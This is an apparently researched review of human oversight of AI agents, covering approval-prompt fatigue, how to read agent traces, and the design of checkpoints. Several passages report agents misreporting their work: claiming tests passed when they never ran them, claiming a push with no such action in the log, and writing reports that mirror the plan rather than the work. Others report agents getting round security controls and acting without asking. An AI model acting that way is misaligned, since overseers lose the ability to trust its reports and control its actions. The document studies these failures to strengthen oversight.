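People often miss rare targets even when their only task is to find them. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) showed this with a simulated baggage-screening task in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*. According to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, the miss rate rose fourfold when the share of bags containing a target fell from 50% to 1%. Trained radiologists and airport screeners show the effect too.

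The effect may be larger for targets that are rarer still. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's response criterion rose by 1.8 standard deviations on average, but their sensitivity did not measurably change. People could still distinguish a knife from a hairdryer, but they needed more evidence before they reported a knife. The true average may be smaller, because small studies tended to report larger shifts, which can be a sign that studies with weak results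 went unpublished.

Some of this shift is sensible, since the right threshold depends partly on how common harmful commands are. The shift becomes a problem when people also raise the threshold for commands that could do severe damage.

It is unclear how strongly the rarity of targets affects people who review agents. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people learned after each decision whether they had been right. When targets are rare, most of that feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. Users of agents seldom get explicit feedback, so laboratory results may overstate the effect on them. But users see many approved commands run without visible trouble, which may serve as the same kind of feedback.

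Rarity may also weaken attention. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, measured how often 60 people's minds wandered as they searched for targets that appeared 10% or 50% of the time. They conclude that mind wandering is the main reason people miss rare targets. If so, the three processes are hard to separate in practice, because reviewing a long series of similar, harmless requests lets the mind wander.

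### One dangerous command among many prompts

Anthropic tested whether people would notice a single dangerous request from an agent. It published the results in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which announced that an automated check would replace most approval prompts for many users. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study in a test environment. They knew the vendor was evaluating them, but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran if they did.

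Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. With so many testers, chance would probably not move this figure by more than about two percentage points. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The fall from 17% to 5% is what we would expect from approval fatigue, but long sessions explain few of the misses. If every tester had seen the dangerous command early, before the session could have worn them down, about 83% would still have approved it, compared with the 86.4% who did.

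The participants may have acquired the habit elsewhere, as people do with warnings that resemble familiar notifications, or they may have failed to recognise the danger. Simon Willison, a programmer, reproduced a chart from the post on his blog with a caption that calls the participants "paid developers", but the post's text calls them professional testers, who might know less about commands than developers.

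Failure to recognise the danger is probably not the main explanation, though. The automated check blocked 89% of the same commands, so the danger was usually identifiable. People also do much better when they know to look for threats. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* reports about 409,000 decisions from a browser game in which players approved or denied a coding agent's commands under time pressure. Players missed a third of all threats, but only 11.7% of the obviously destructive ones, such as a command to delete everything on the disk. About 34% of the commands were threats, so players had good reason to expect them.

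Anthropic's testers had less reason to care, because they were not working on their own code and the post mentions no consequences for them if they approved a wrong action. A developer who could lose a week's work might read more carefully. On the other hand, people who know they are being evaluated may be more careful than usual.

The decline over the session may also reflect differences between testers. Suppose careful testers refuse 20% of dangerous commands at any point in a session and hasty testers refuse 5%. If four-fifths of the testers who saw the command early were careful, and all of those who saw it late were hasty, the refusal rate would fall from 17% to 5% even though nobody's attention had declined. Hasty testers could make up more of the late group if they got through more prompts in the same time. Anthropic does not report how many testers saw the command at each stage, or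 how the vendor decided when to show it.

The browser game data partly address this problem, because scalex.dev grouped the games by how many commands the player completed. In every group, players missed fewer threats after the first few commands, then more towards the end. This suggests people can become less accurate within a session. But an average game lasted only about ten commands, and players may have rushed because the clock was running out.

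Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, which supported the product change announced in the same post. That doesn't make the figures wrong, but independent researchers can't check them without the commands and the data for each tester. The finding that most people approved a clearly dangerous command would hold even if the figures were off by a fair amount, but the estimate of their decline over a session is much less reliable.

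### What the refusal rate for harmless prompts would reveal

Anthropic does not report how often the testers refused harmless prompts. Without that rate, readers cannot calculate the testers' sensitivity (d′) or response criterion (c), because both depend on the refusal rates for harmful and harmless prompts.

The post does say that ordinary users of Claude Code refuse 3% of permission prompts. If the testers refused 3% of the harmless ones, their d′ was about 0.8 and their criterion about 1.5. They would have had a modest ability to recognise danger but needed a great deal of suspicion before refusing anything. Other assumptions lead to different conclusions:

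| Assumed share of harmless prompts refused | Sensitivity (d′) | Response criterion (c) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| 3% | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| 13.6% | 0 | 1.1 |

In the last row, the testers refuse harmless and dangerous commands equally often, so their refusals are no better than random. In the first row, they can tell the two kinds of command apart fairly well but approve nearly everything.

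The 3% may be a poor guide to the testers' behaviour. Users refuse prompts for many reasons besides danger, such as the agent being about to edit the wrong file. Someone with no stake in the code might rarely refuse for those other reasons.

The same gap makes the decline over a session hard to interpret. If testers refused 3% of harmless prompts throughout, their d′ fell from about 0.9 early in a session to about 0.2 after 50 prompts, and by the end they could barely tell a dangerous command from a safe one. If their refusals of harmless prompts instead fell from 3% to 0.5%, their d′ stayed at about 0.9 and they just became more willing to approve. In the first case, the testers might need a break or clearer prompts. In the second, they could still recognise danger but might need a reason to act on it, such as knowing that some prompts are tests.

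Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, measured how often people refused excessive actions and necessary ones. In one group, 34 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day with the same assigned tasks and decided whether to allow each of its 18 actions. Eleven actions were necessary for the tasks, and seven went beyond them, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. People refused 142 of the 238 excessive actions (60%) and about 6% of the necessary ones. These rates give a d′ of about 1.8 and a criterion of about 0.7.

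Yan's participants therefore distinguished excessive actions from acceptable ones fairly well. Unlike in Anthropic's study, the prompts described each action in plain language, excessive actions were common (7 of 18), and the session was short. We cannot tell which of these differences mattered, but the result shows that people do not inevitably approve whatever an agent asks to do.

### What a 97% approval rate means

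In March 2026, Anthropic reported in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. By August the rate had risen to 97%. Anthropic says most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but argues that such a high rate suggests many users approve reflexively.

The rate alone is weak evidence for this. Suppose 10 of 5,000 prompts are harmful. A perfect reviewer would approve 4,990 of them, or 99.8%, so a reviewer who approves 97% is actually refusing far too many. Those 150 refusals could include all ten harmful commands or none of them:

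| Reviewer | Harmful commands refused, out of 10 | Harmless commands refused, out of 4,990 | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches everything harmful | 10 | 140 | 97% |
| Catches as many as Anthropic's testers | 1.4 | 148.6 | 97% |
| Catches nothing harmful | 0 | 150 | 97% |

If one command in 500 were harmful, someone who answers 100 prompts a day would see ten harmful commands in 50 working days. At the testers' catch rate of 13.6%, that person would approve between eight and nine of them. The one-in-500 figure is only an illustration, and the real share could be much lower.

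An approval rate measures how often the prompts change what the agent does. At 97%, at most three prompts in 100 stop an action, and users spend time on the other 97 without affecting the outcome. Users are able to refuse, since they reject 39% of the plans that the same agent presents. But plans and single commands differ in too many ways for this to prove that people read plans more carefully than commands.

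The rise from 93% to 97% means the share of refusals fell by more than half in about five months. Users may have become less careful, but the agent may also have proposed fewer bad commands, or the users who refused most may have switched to the automated check. The mix of prompts may have changed too. For example, users can run an agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it needs less permission. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that approving commands automatically inside a sandbox cuts the number of prompts by 84%. If many users adopt such measures, the remaining prompts are no longer comparable with the earlier ones. Anthropic doesn't explain in either post how it counted approvals, so the two figures may also have been measured differently.

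Interviews provide more direct evidence of reflexive approval. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they became less careful over time, clicked through familiar prompts, and sometimes skipped review when they were in a hurry. According to the study, repeated approval should therefore not be read as growing trust.

*Let the Agent Do It?* points out that agents generally look for another way to reach the goal after a refusal. The alternative may also need approval, and a user who expects this has another reason to approve the first request.

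### How users avoid the prompts

Many users of Claude Code have arranged to see fewer approval prompts. According to Anthropic, by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a standing rule that let the agent run certain shell commands (typed instructions to the computer) without asking. That share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Sixty-two percent had switched prompts off at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions began with prompts off.

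These standing rules are often much broader than they look. About 5% of users allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed any command that ran through an interpreter such as Python. Anthropic considers the two kinds of rule practically equivalent because a Python script can delete files, send data or start other programs, even though the second kind appears limited to one program.

A standing rule also applies to situations the user wasn't thinking about when they made it. Suppose the assistant asks to delete a temporary file, and the user clicks "don't ask again". If it later deletes 140 old files, including a signed contract, no prompt appears. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, such permissions reduce fatigue but silently widen what the user trusts the assistant to do.

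Users who avoid prompts may lose little protection if they were barely reading them. If each prompt takes five seconds, answering 5,000 takes about seven hours. At a 13.6% catch rate, this stops 1.4 harmful commands, or about one for every five hours of work. For a user whose time is worth $30 an hour, the prompts are worth answering only if a harmful command causes more than about $150 of damage on average. Many developers keep earlier versions of their code and can undo most mistakes for less than that. But a rare command can do far more damage than the average, such as deleting a company's customer records, and the harm may fall on someone other than the user who switched off the prompts.

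Prompts may also be hard to use well. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files and found that user review was a factor in 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had set the agent to approve everything automatically. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information to judge, usually because it showed a command without its effect on the files. For example, approving a request to run a short, routine-looking setup script lets the agent do whatever the script contains, and reading the prompt carefully reveals little about what that is.

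The 80 reports don't show that automatic approval is more dangerous, because there is no count of the sessions that went well. They make up 28% of the total, close to the 25% of Claude Code sessions that start with prompts off. If the reports came from similar users, automatic approval would be only slightly more common in sessions that went wrong than in sessions overall. But the reports also cover other agents, and people don't report every problem, so the comparison is inconclusive.

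In Yan's experiment, people who saw fewer approval prompts were no better at rejecting excessive actions, which suggests that approval fatigue is not the whole problem. People who saw all 18 prompts approved 40% of the excessive actions. In a second group of 44 people, a model approved eight of the harmless actions itself, which left ten prompts, seven of them for excessive actions. This group approved 46% of the excessive actions. A third group of 35 people set standing rules in advance, saw about 11 prompts each, and approved 67% of the excessive actions they were asked about.

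The people who set rules may have felt that they had taken care of the risks, even though they mostly postponed the decision by choosing "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. The comparison with the third group is also imperfect, because Yan assigned some later recruits only to that group, and its members saw only the actions that their own rules had not settled. Eighteen prompts may also be too few to cause much fatigue, in which case cutting them to ten could not have reduced it much.

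## Why reading an agent's record of its work can leave errors unnoticed

Users who switch off approval prompts can still check the agent's work afterwards, usually by reading its trace, the record it shows of its plan, steps, reasons and sources. After the trip change, the assistant's trace might contain the plan, a line for every page it opened and button it clicked, screenshots of the airline's and hotel's websites, and a closing message that the trip is now on Thursday. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that the developers combine this kind of review with setting limits in advance, planning with the agent and watching it work.

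A full trace is long, and most of it doesn't help with checking. *HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) examined the traces of 96 web tasks and marked the steps a person would need to see to verify the answer. The agents took an average of 12.3 steps per task, and only 3.1 of those were needed for verification. The rest were mostly page loads, dead ends and failed attempts.

A summary of an agent's record removes irrelevant detail but can also leave out the faulty step. If the agent picked the wrong Thursday in a hotel's calendar, a reviewer who reads "moved the hotel to Thursday" can't see the mistake without the screenshot of the calendar.

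Coding agents' closing reports are very short compared with the work they describe. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared reports with logs from 5,851 real coding sessions. A typical session had 59 actions, and a typical report made four claims. They calculate that a report refers to about one action in eleven. This mostly reflects how short the reports are, because the method matched each claim to at most one action, so four claims could cover no more than 7% of 59 actions.

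Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's examples are more worrying than the average. One agent reported that all tests passed, although it had searched the test files but never run them. Another reported sending its changes to the shared copy of the code, but its log contained no such action. The researchers could not reliably estimate how common such claims are, because the language model they used to check claims often disagreed with their own reading of the logs.

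### Errors that users missed in a web agent's work

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people find errors in traces. The studies used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft Research interface for an agent that browses the web, runs code and handles files. The interface shows the agent's plan, a description of each action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots. In the first study, 12 employees of a large technology company gave the agent three tasks at once and could step in at any time.

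The final result was wrong in 1 of 9 attempts to put a Hawaiian pizza in a restaurant's online cart, 5 of 10 attempts to list all the tuna appetisers on a recipe site, and 10 of 12 attempts to work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes. These figures combine the agent's failures with the reviewers', so they are not rates of over-reliance. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and made an estimate. Three participants noticed, but none of them got to the right answer.

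In the one failed pizza attempt, the participant had also asked for garlic puffs and fries. The agent's log recorded that it had added three items to the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart in the browser held only two. The participant could easily have checked the cart in the interface's live view of the browser, but probably saw no need to because the log already listed all three items.

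Other participants had doubts but did not follow them up. One noticed that the agent was taking aquarium prices from an unofficial website, which defeated the purpose, but decided to trust it anyway.

### Three ways to shorten a trace

The participants found the trace wordy and repetitive, so the researchers designed three shorter displays. The flowchart showed the agent's main actions. The citation display was a short paragraph justifying the answer, with phrases that linked to the relevant screenshots. The specification display was a checklist of requirements for the answer, followed by the agent's assumptions, for example that the family did not want a museum pass that covers guests.

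Twelve people, eight of them from the first study, used each display to judge two wrong answers and one right one. They always had access to the full trace as well.

| Display | Correct judgments of wrong answers | Correct judgments of right answers | Average time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

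The specification display looks best, but each display came with its own three tasks, so it may have had errors that were easier to spot. The gap between 39% and 65% is also only six judgments out of 23. People took longer with the specification display and opened the full trace more often, eight times compared with four for the flowchart and two for the citations. Some of its advantage may therefore come from people reading the full trace, which the display was meant to replace.

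Participants liked the full trace least on average, yet those asked which display would best help them check an answer ranked it first.

### Faster checks and misplaced confidence

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built the checklist into the full trace, so that clicking a requirement took the user to the relevant step and screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this display and four with the ordinary trace. Half the answers were wrong. Participants could browse the web freely and had about five minutes per answer.

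The researchers report the results as Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two averages in units of the scores' usual spread:

g = (average with new display − average with old display) ÷ standard deviation × small-sample correction

For example, when participants accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence on a scale from 1 to 7 was 4.82 with the new display and 3.64 with the old one. Dividing the difference of 1.18 by the standard deviation of about 1.35 gives 0.88. Small samples tend to exaggerate this ratio, so the correction multiplies it by 0.96, which gives a g of about 0.85. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

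When participants correctly identified a wrong answer, they did so faster with the new display (g = −0.65). Over all answers, the saving in time was smaller (−0.29). Accuracy barely changed (0.18), rising from 73% to 77%. The published averages also imply how many answers of each kind people accepted and refused:

| | Old display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted, out of 24 | 11 | 11 |
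| Right answers refused, out of 24 | 2 | 0 |
| Average time to identify a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a right answer | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 |

Over-reliance was 46% with both displays. People caught no more errors with the new display, and the small gain in accuracy came entirely from the two correct answers they had rejected with the old one.

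With the old display, people were 1.4 points more confident when they accepted a right answer than when they accepted a wrong one. That difference disappeared with the new display, so their confidence no longer helped distinguish the right answers they accepted from the wrong ones. A user who rechecks answers they feel unsure about would catch some errors with the old display, but that habit would be much less useful with the new one.

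With only twelve participants, the study leaves both effects uncertain. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well, runs from −0.52 to 0.94 for accuracy, so the new display could make people moderately worse at judging answers or much better. The interval for the faster error finding runs from −1.54 to 0.12, which includes zero, so the display may not help people find errors faster.

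For confidence in wrong answers, the interval runs from 0.01 to 1.88, so it only just excludes zero. Even this interval is too narrow, because the calculation treats 22 judgments from 12 participants as if they came from 22 different people. The researchers also compared several outcomes, which made it more likely that one would stand out by chance.

If the true effect on accuracy were 0.18, an experiment in which each person used only one display would need nearly 500 people per display to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Having everyone use both displays would reduce that number, but not to anywhere near 12.

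The gain in speed is more believable because Zhang and colleagues found one too. Their system, HANSEL, picks out the web pages that an agent relied on and reopens them with the agent's searches and filters still applied and the evidence highlighted. They had 14 people check eight answers, half of them wrong, and correct any errors they found. People who ended with the right answer took an average of 130 seconds with HANSEL and 168 seconds with an ordinary display of source links. (Both displays included the step-by-step trace.)

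Accuracy was 82% with HANSEL and 75% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When the agent was wrong, participants reached the right answer in 19 of 28 cases with HANSEL and 17 of 28 without it. Better displays seem to save time, but neither experiment shows that they help people catch more errors.

### Taking a sensible process as proof

In their second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked participants to explain each judgment. When participants accepted a wrong answer, their most common explanation was that the agent's process seemed reasonable or logical. Participants also detected errors least often with the flowchart, which shows little except the process.

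Checking an agent's process is useful because a bad process is a good reason to doubt the result. One participant correctly rejected an answer because the task required checking whether a reviewer had a child, and the agent never did. But a good process is only weak evidence that the agent carried it out correctly. For example, "Open the calendar, choose Thursday, confirm" is a sensible way to move a hotel booking, but an agent can follow those steps and still choose the wrong Thursday.

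Suppose that 5% of an agent's results are wrong, and that the process looks reasonable for 90% of the right results and 80% of the wrong ones. A result whose process looks reasonable then still has about a 4.5% chance of being wrong, so a user who feels reassured by the process is giving it too much weight.

### What the trace leaves out

Many of an agent's errors are omissions, which a list of its actions does not show. In most of the failed attempts to list tuna appetisers, the agent never scrolled down to the recipes in the site's appetiser section. A user could confirm every step in such a trace and still have an incomplete list. One participant pointed out that people can check the path the agent took, but not the other sources it might have used.

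Missing steps are harder to notice than false ones in written reasoning too. In *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025), 800 people each read a language model's reasoning about whether the behaviour in an illustrated scenario was morally acceptable. The researchers left some of the reasoning sound and damaged the rest by removing a necessary step, adding a contradiction or inserting an invented detail. They then asked participants whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error.

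Participants reported an error in 39% of the texts with a missing step, 69% of those with a contradiction, and 66% of those with an invention. They also reported an error in 15.5% of the sound texts. These rates give a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.75 for missing steps and about 1.5 for contradictions. The texts contained moral reasoning, which is very different from a log of clicks. Being asked directly about errors probably made participants look harder than they otherwise would, so real users might miss even more.

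Displays can show some of what is missing. Participants in the second study valued the specification display partly because it listed what the agent had failed to find, and the interface in the third study marked each requirement as met, contradicted or unknown. However, a display can include only gaps that somebody has recognised. The researchers prepared these checklists by hand, and a system that produced them automatically would make mistakes. HANSEL, which selects its evidence automatically, missed about 14% of the pages that human annotators considered necessary.

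### When the user's standard changes

People also change what they want while the agent works. In the first study, one participant noticed that the agent had found only five of the six tuna recipes and decided that five was probably good enough. Others added dishes to their order after seeing the menu.

A participant who accepts five recipes may have sensibly decided that the sixth isn't worth the effort of another search, or may have lowered their standard to fit what the agent delivered. An observer can't easily tell which, and the participant may not know either. Researchers may therefore count some results as missed errors even though users would be content with them.

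Sometimes the user has not set a standard, and the agent sets one for them. The aquarium charged different prices on different days. Of the three participants who noticed, one wanted the agent to use the average price, one the highest price and one the weekend price. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington state, whose residents pay less, and only two participants noticed. For a children's museum in the same city, the agent consistently assumed that the family lived in the state.

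The difference seems to have come from the websites, because the aquarium's required visitors to tick a box to claim residency and the museum's showed all its prices on one page. Each calculation was correct given its assumption, so a user who checked the arithmetic would have found no error, even if the answer was useless to their family.

### When the agent describes its own work

A trace is partly the agent's own account, and reading it leads people to make some checks and neglect others. Participants in the third study often confirmed that the arithmetic was right, or that the screenshots matched the text, and missed errors elsewhere. These checks show whether the account is consistent, but it can be consistent even when the agent has misunderstood the task.

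The checklist in that study also repeated the agent's mistakes, displaying a green tick next to any requirement that was wrongly recorded as met in the trace. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that these ticks may have contributed to the misplaced confidence. An independent checker could have withheld some of them, so the result does not show that all checklists mislead reviewers.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich argue that agents' reports resemble the plan more when the work departs from it. They sorted the steps in each plan, log and report into six types, such as reading, editing and running commands, and measured whether the report's sequence of steps was closer to the plan's or the log's. The more the work departed from the plan, the more the report resembled the plan instead of the work.

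This pattern results partly from how the study measures drift. A report can fit the plan better than the log only when the two differ, and when an agent carries out every planned step in order, the log contains the whole plan. The drift may therefore be weaker than it appears, but the result still gives a reason to compare the report with the log after a change of plan. No people read the reports in this study, so it can't show how many readers the drift would mislead.

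The tone of an account can also affect whether people report errors. In the experiment by Park and colleagues, the odds that people would report an error were about 40% lower when the account used confident wording, such as "clearly" and "without doubt", than when it used neutral wording. Confident wording did not measurably change how much people agreed with the conclusion or how much they said they trusted the system. It may have made them less willing to report any error, real or imagined, without making them worse at telling the two apart.

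People also often miss deception by a compromised agent, so they cannot count on noticing when its account is dishonest.

### Whether explanations reduce over-reliance

Earlier experiments on advice showed that explanations can make people accept good and bad advice alike, though designers often hope an explanation will expose a wrong answer. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) offer a reason in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. A person who receives an AI's answer can do the task alone, check the answer, or accept it without checking. An explanation reduces over-reliance only if it makes checking easy enough to be worth doing.

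If reading an explanation takes as much work as doing the task, people have no new reason to check the answer. For example, checking the explanation of a reading-comprehension answer may take as long as rereading the passage. In a large maze, however, following a marked route is much easier than finding one.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this in five studies with 731 people, who worked with a simulated AI to find the exits of mazes. Explanations didn't affect over-reliance in easy mazes but reduced it in harder ones. They also helped more when they were easier to understand, and people accepted fewer wrong answers when the reward for accuracy was larger. Over-reliance therefore seems to depend on effort and reward, as the earlier inequality for when to check would predict.

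A later experiment with language-model answers is consistent with this argument but was not designed to test it. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people eight two-choice factual questions, each with a language model's answer, which was right half the time. Participants could open any sources provided but were told not to search the web.

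| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| An explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Links to sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

People accepted both right and wrong answers more often when the answers came with explanations. When the answers came with sources but no explanation, people accepted more of the right answers and fewer of the wrong ones. If an explanation consists of further claims by the same model, readers have little to check it against. A link leads to evidence that the model did not write, and readers can open it with a click.

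People also accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself (70%) than when it was consistent (83%). Noticing a contradiction takes little more effort than reading. But only three questions had contradictory explanations, and those questions may have differed in other ways.

Providing sources is far from a complete remedy. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened one. When the model was wrong, people who opened a source gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had sources but didn't open any. Those who opened one may have been more careful to begin with. The researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong, which is why participants with no explanation or sources accepted wrong answers more often than right ones.

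The experiments on traces are harder to reconcile with the argument about the effort of checking. Both new displays made checking faster, but neither clearly reduced over-reliance, possibly because they made it easier to check what the agent had done, while some of the errors were things it had left out. In terms of the inequality, the effort of a check (c) fell, but the chance of finding the error (d) stayed about the same.

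In both experiments, the researchers had also told participants to check the answers. In the third study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, participants spent nearly four minutes on each answer with either display, so few of them can have accepted answers without looking. The argument about effort concerns whether people check at all, and several participants said they would not make this much effort in everyday life. If a display cut a check from four minutes to one, some of them might be more willing to check, even if it did not improve the accuracy of people who already do. To measure that benefit, researchers would have to let people skip the check and do something else.

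## Which decisions to put to the user, and in what form

Nobody can check everything an agent does, however good the display, so the agent's designer has to decide which actions to ask the user about, whether to ask about single actions or whole plans, and what each request should contain. Researchers have tested a few of these choices on people reviewing agents. Others are inferred from experiments on different tasks, and some have only been proposed.

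### Which actions are worth a question

The inequality for when to check, q × d × L > c, can also help a designer decide when the agent should ask. The table applies it to five actions from the running example, using invented figures and a user whose time is worth $30 an hour.

| Action | Can the user undo it? | What the user may know that the agent doesn't | Value of asking (q × d × L) | Cost of asking (c) |
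|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sending the reworded email | No | What they meant to say | 1/20 × 80% × $200 = $8.00 | 1 minute, $0.50 |
| Cancelling the flight | Only by paying again | Which Thursday they meant | 1/50 × 90% × $300 = $5.40 | 30 seconds, $0.25 |
| Reserving a room with free cancellation | Yes | Which area suits them | 1/20 × 90% × $2 = $0.09 | 30 seconds, $0.25 |
| Deleting 140 files, shown as a list of names | No | Which files matter | 1/1,000 × 1% × $2,000 = $0.02 | 10 seconds, $0.08 |
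| Looking up flight times | Nothing to undo | Nothing | About $0 | 10 seconds, $0.08 |

Based on these figures, the assistant should ask about the email and the flight, but reserve the room and look up the times without asking. A mistake in the email or the flight would cause a sizeable loss, and both depend on something only the user knows, so the user is likely to catch an error with a quick check.

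The deletion carries the largest loss, yet showing the user a list of file names is worth only two cents. This low value doesn't justify deleting the files without asking. The designer can drop a question that is worth little because the loss is small, but should change the question or the action if the value is low because the user can't find the error. The assistant could ask only about the three files that contain signatures, which raises d, or move all 140 files to a recycle bin, which lowers L.

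This way of choosing questions is mostly untested. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends similar criteria, with an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity determining which decisions go to a person. In Yan's experiment, the closest test so far, people did not catch more of the excessive actions when a model approved the harmless ones for them.

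The Singapore document also proposes relaxing approvals once an agent has demonstrated its reliability. Demonstrating that serious errors are rare takes a long record. An agent would have to make about 3,000 deletions without a harmful one to show, with 95% confidence, that fewer than one in 1,000 is harmful, and this assumes that someone would have noticed any harmful deletion.

### How often to interrupt a long task

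In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) treat the timing of checks as a scheduling problem. They first watched eight people supervise existing agents, and seven disliked checking only at the end. When a result looked wrong, people usually went through the steps from the beginning, found the first error, told the agent how to fix it, and waited while it redid the rest.

Their model places checkpoints where they minimise the expected time for this whole routine. If the user has confirmed everything up to step i and the next checkpoint is at step j, the expected time to finish the task is:

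T(i, j) = confirm + P(no error) × T*(j) + Σ P(first error at m) × [diagnose + correct + redo + T*(m − 1)]

Here m is the step with the first error, the sum runs over every step from i + 1 to j, and T* is the shortest expected time from a given step to the end. The model works backwards from the last step, finding the best next checkpoint for each position.

Suppose an agent takes eight steps of 20 seconds each and makes a mistake at step 2. If the user checks only at the end, the agent has to redo seven steps, which takes 140 seconds. With a checkpoint after step 4, it has to redo only three, which takes 60 seconds. If the mistake comes at step 8, the earlier checkpoint saves no work and takes some of the user's time.

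Zhou and colleagues tested the schedule on 48 people who supervised a simulated agent as it filled a shopping cart, edited images and played a cooking game. Checkpoints cut the average time per task by 13.5%, from 265 to 229 seconds, and 39 of the 48 people preferred them to a single check at the end. The time saved depended on when the error occurred. Checkpoints cut the time by about 29% when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late.

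Interrupting the user to check for errors would help less with a more reliable agent. Six of each participant's seven trials contained an error, and the model used to schedule interruptions assumed that the agent got 87.5% to 93% of steps right. At 87.5%, the agent has a 34% chance of completing an eight-step task without an error. At 99%, the chance is 92%, so users would find nothing wrong at most interruptions, and the model would schedule fewer of them.

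The model also sets d to 100%, which means that a user who checks a step always recognises an error. In the study of eight people, participants missed an existing error in 5 of 40 trials. The model measures only time, so an email to the wrong person counts only as the seconds it takes to send another. Zhou and colleagues' experiment therefore tests checkpoints as a way to save time, but not as a way to prevent harm. For high-stakes actions, they suggest compulsory checkpoints whatever the agent's accuracy.

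Designers could let users choose how often to check, but users may choose badly. Participants wanted few interruptions for a task as trivial as shopping, but the agent often made mistakes, which frustrated them.

### Failures that people expect to miss

A schedule of checks helps only with errors that people can see. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) studied what goes wrong when people hand tasks to agents. They collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, used a language model to find the 4,367 that described an agent handling a task in a way the user did not want, and sorted the failures into 23 types. Then 73 experienced users each read and rated short scenarios of five types.

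People expected the types of failure they rated as more severe to be harder to notice, with a correlation of −0.61. These severe failures included getting round a security control, taking a consequential action without asking, and reporting work that the agent had not done. In the inequality, L therefore tends to be high where d is low. A designer can't rely on users to discover such failures afterwards. Better approval prompts won't help if the agent never shows one, so something other than the agent has to decide when it must stop and ask.

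These ratings are the opinions of 14 to 17 people per type about how noticeable a failure would be. Mittal and colleagues did not measure whether anyone noticed one. People who had experienced a failure rated it as easier to notice, but they could only report failures they had noticed.

Agents can also ask too much. The posts contained 276 complaints about agents that took consequential actions without asking and 81 about agents that asked needlessly. Raters gave needless questions a severity of only 1.9 out of 5. These figures are weak evidence that designers should err on the side of asking, because people rated a single scenario, and a needless question that does little harm once does much more when it comes 50 times a day. The number of posts is also a poor guide to how common a failure is, since across the 23 types it did not correlate with how many raters had experienced the failure.

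The most frequent complaint, making up 15% of the failures, was that an agent kept running without making progress. Approval prompts are a poor defence against this because each action may look reasonable on its own. A limit on time or spending would stop the agent, and one participant described setting such limits.

For other failures, Mittal and colleagues propose that agents preview a task in a dry run, group their actions by goal while they work, and support their final report with screenshots or replays. They did not test these ideas, and the experiments on traces suggest that making an agent's work easier to check does not guarantee that people will check it better.

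### Reviewing a plan or each action

Claude Code's users refuse 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of its requests to take a single action, according to Anthropic. People may well read plans more carefully, but a plan also shows them how the agent has understood the task, so they may refuse a sound plan because they prefer a different approach. Once they have accepted a plan, few of the commands that follow should surprise them.

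The two percentages also can't be compared directly, because a plan covers a whole task, while the same task may need many approvals. If a task needs 16 approvals and the user has a 3% chance of refusing each one, independently of the others, the chance of at least one refusal is 1 − 0.97¹⁶, or 39%. Users might therefore object just as often per task under either kind of review.

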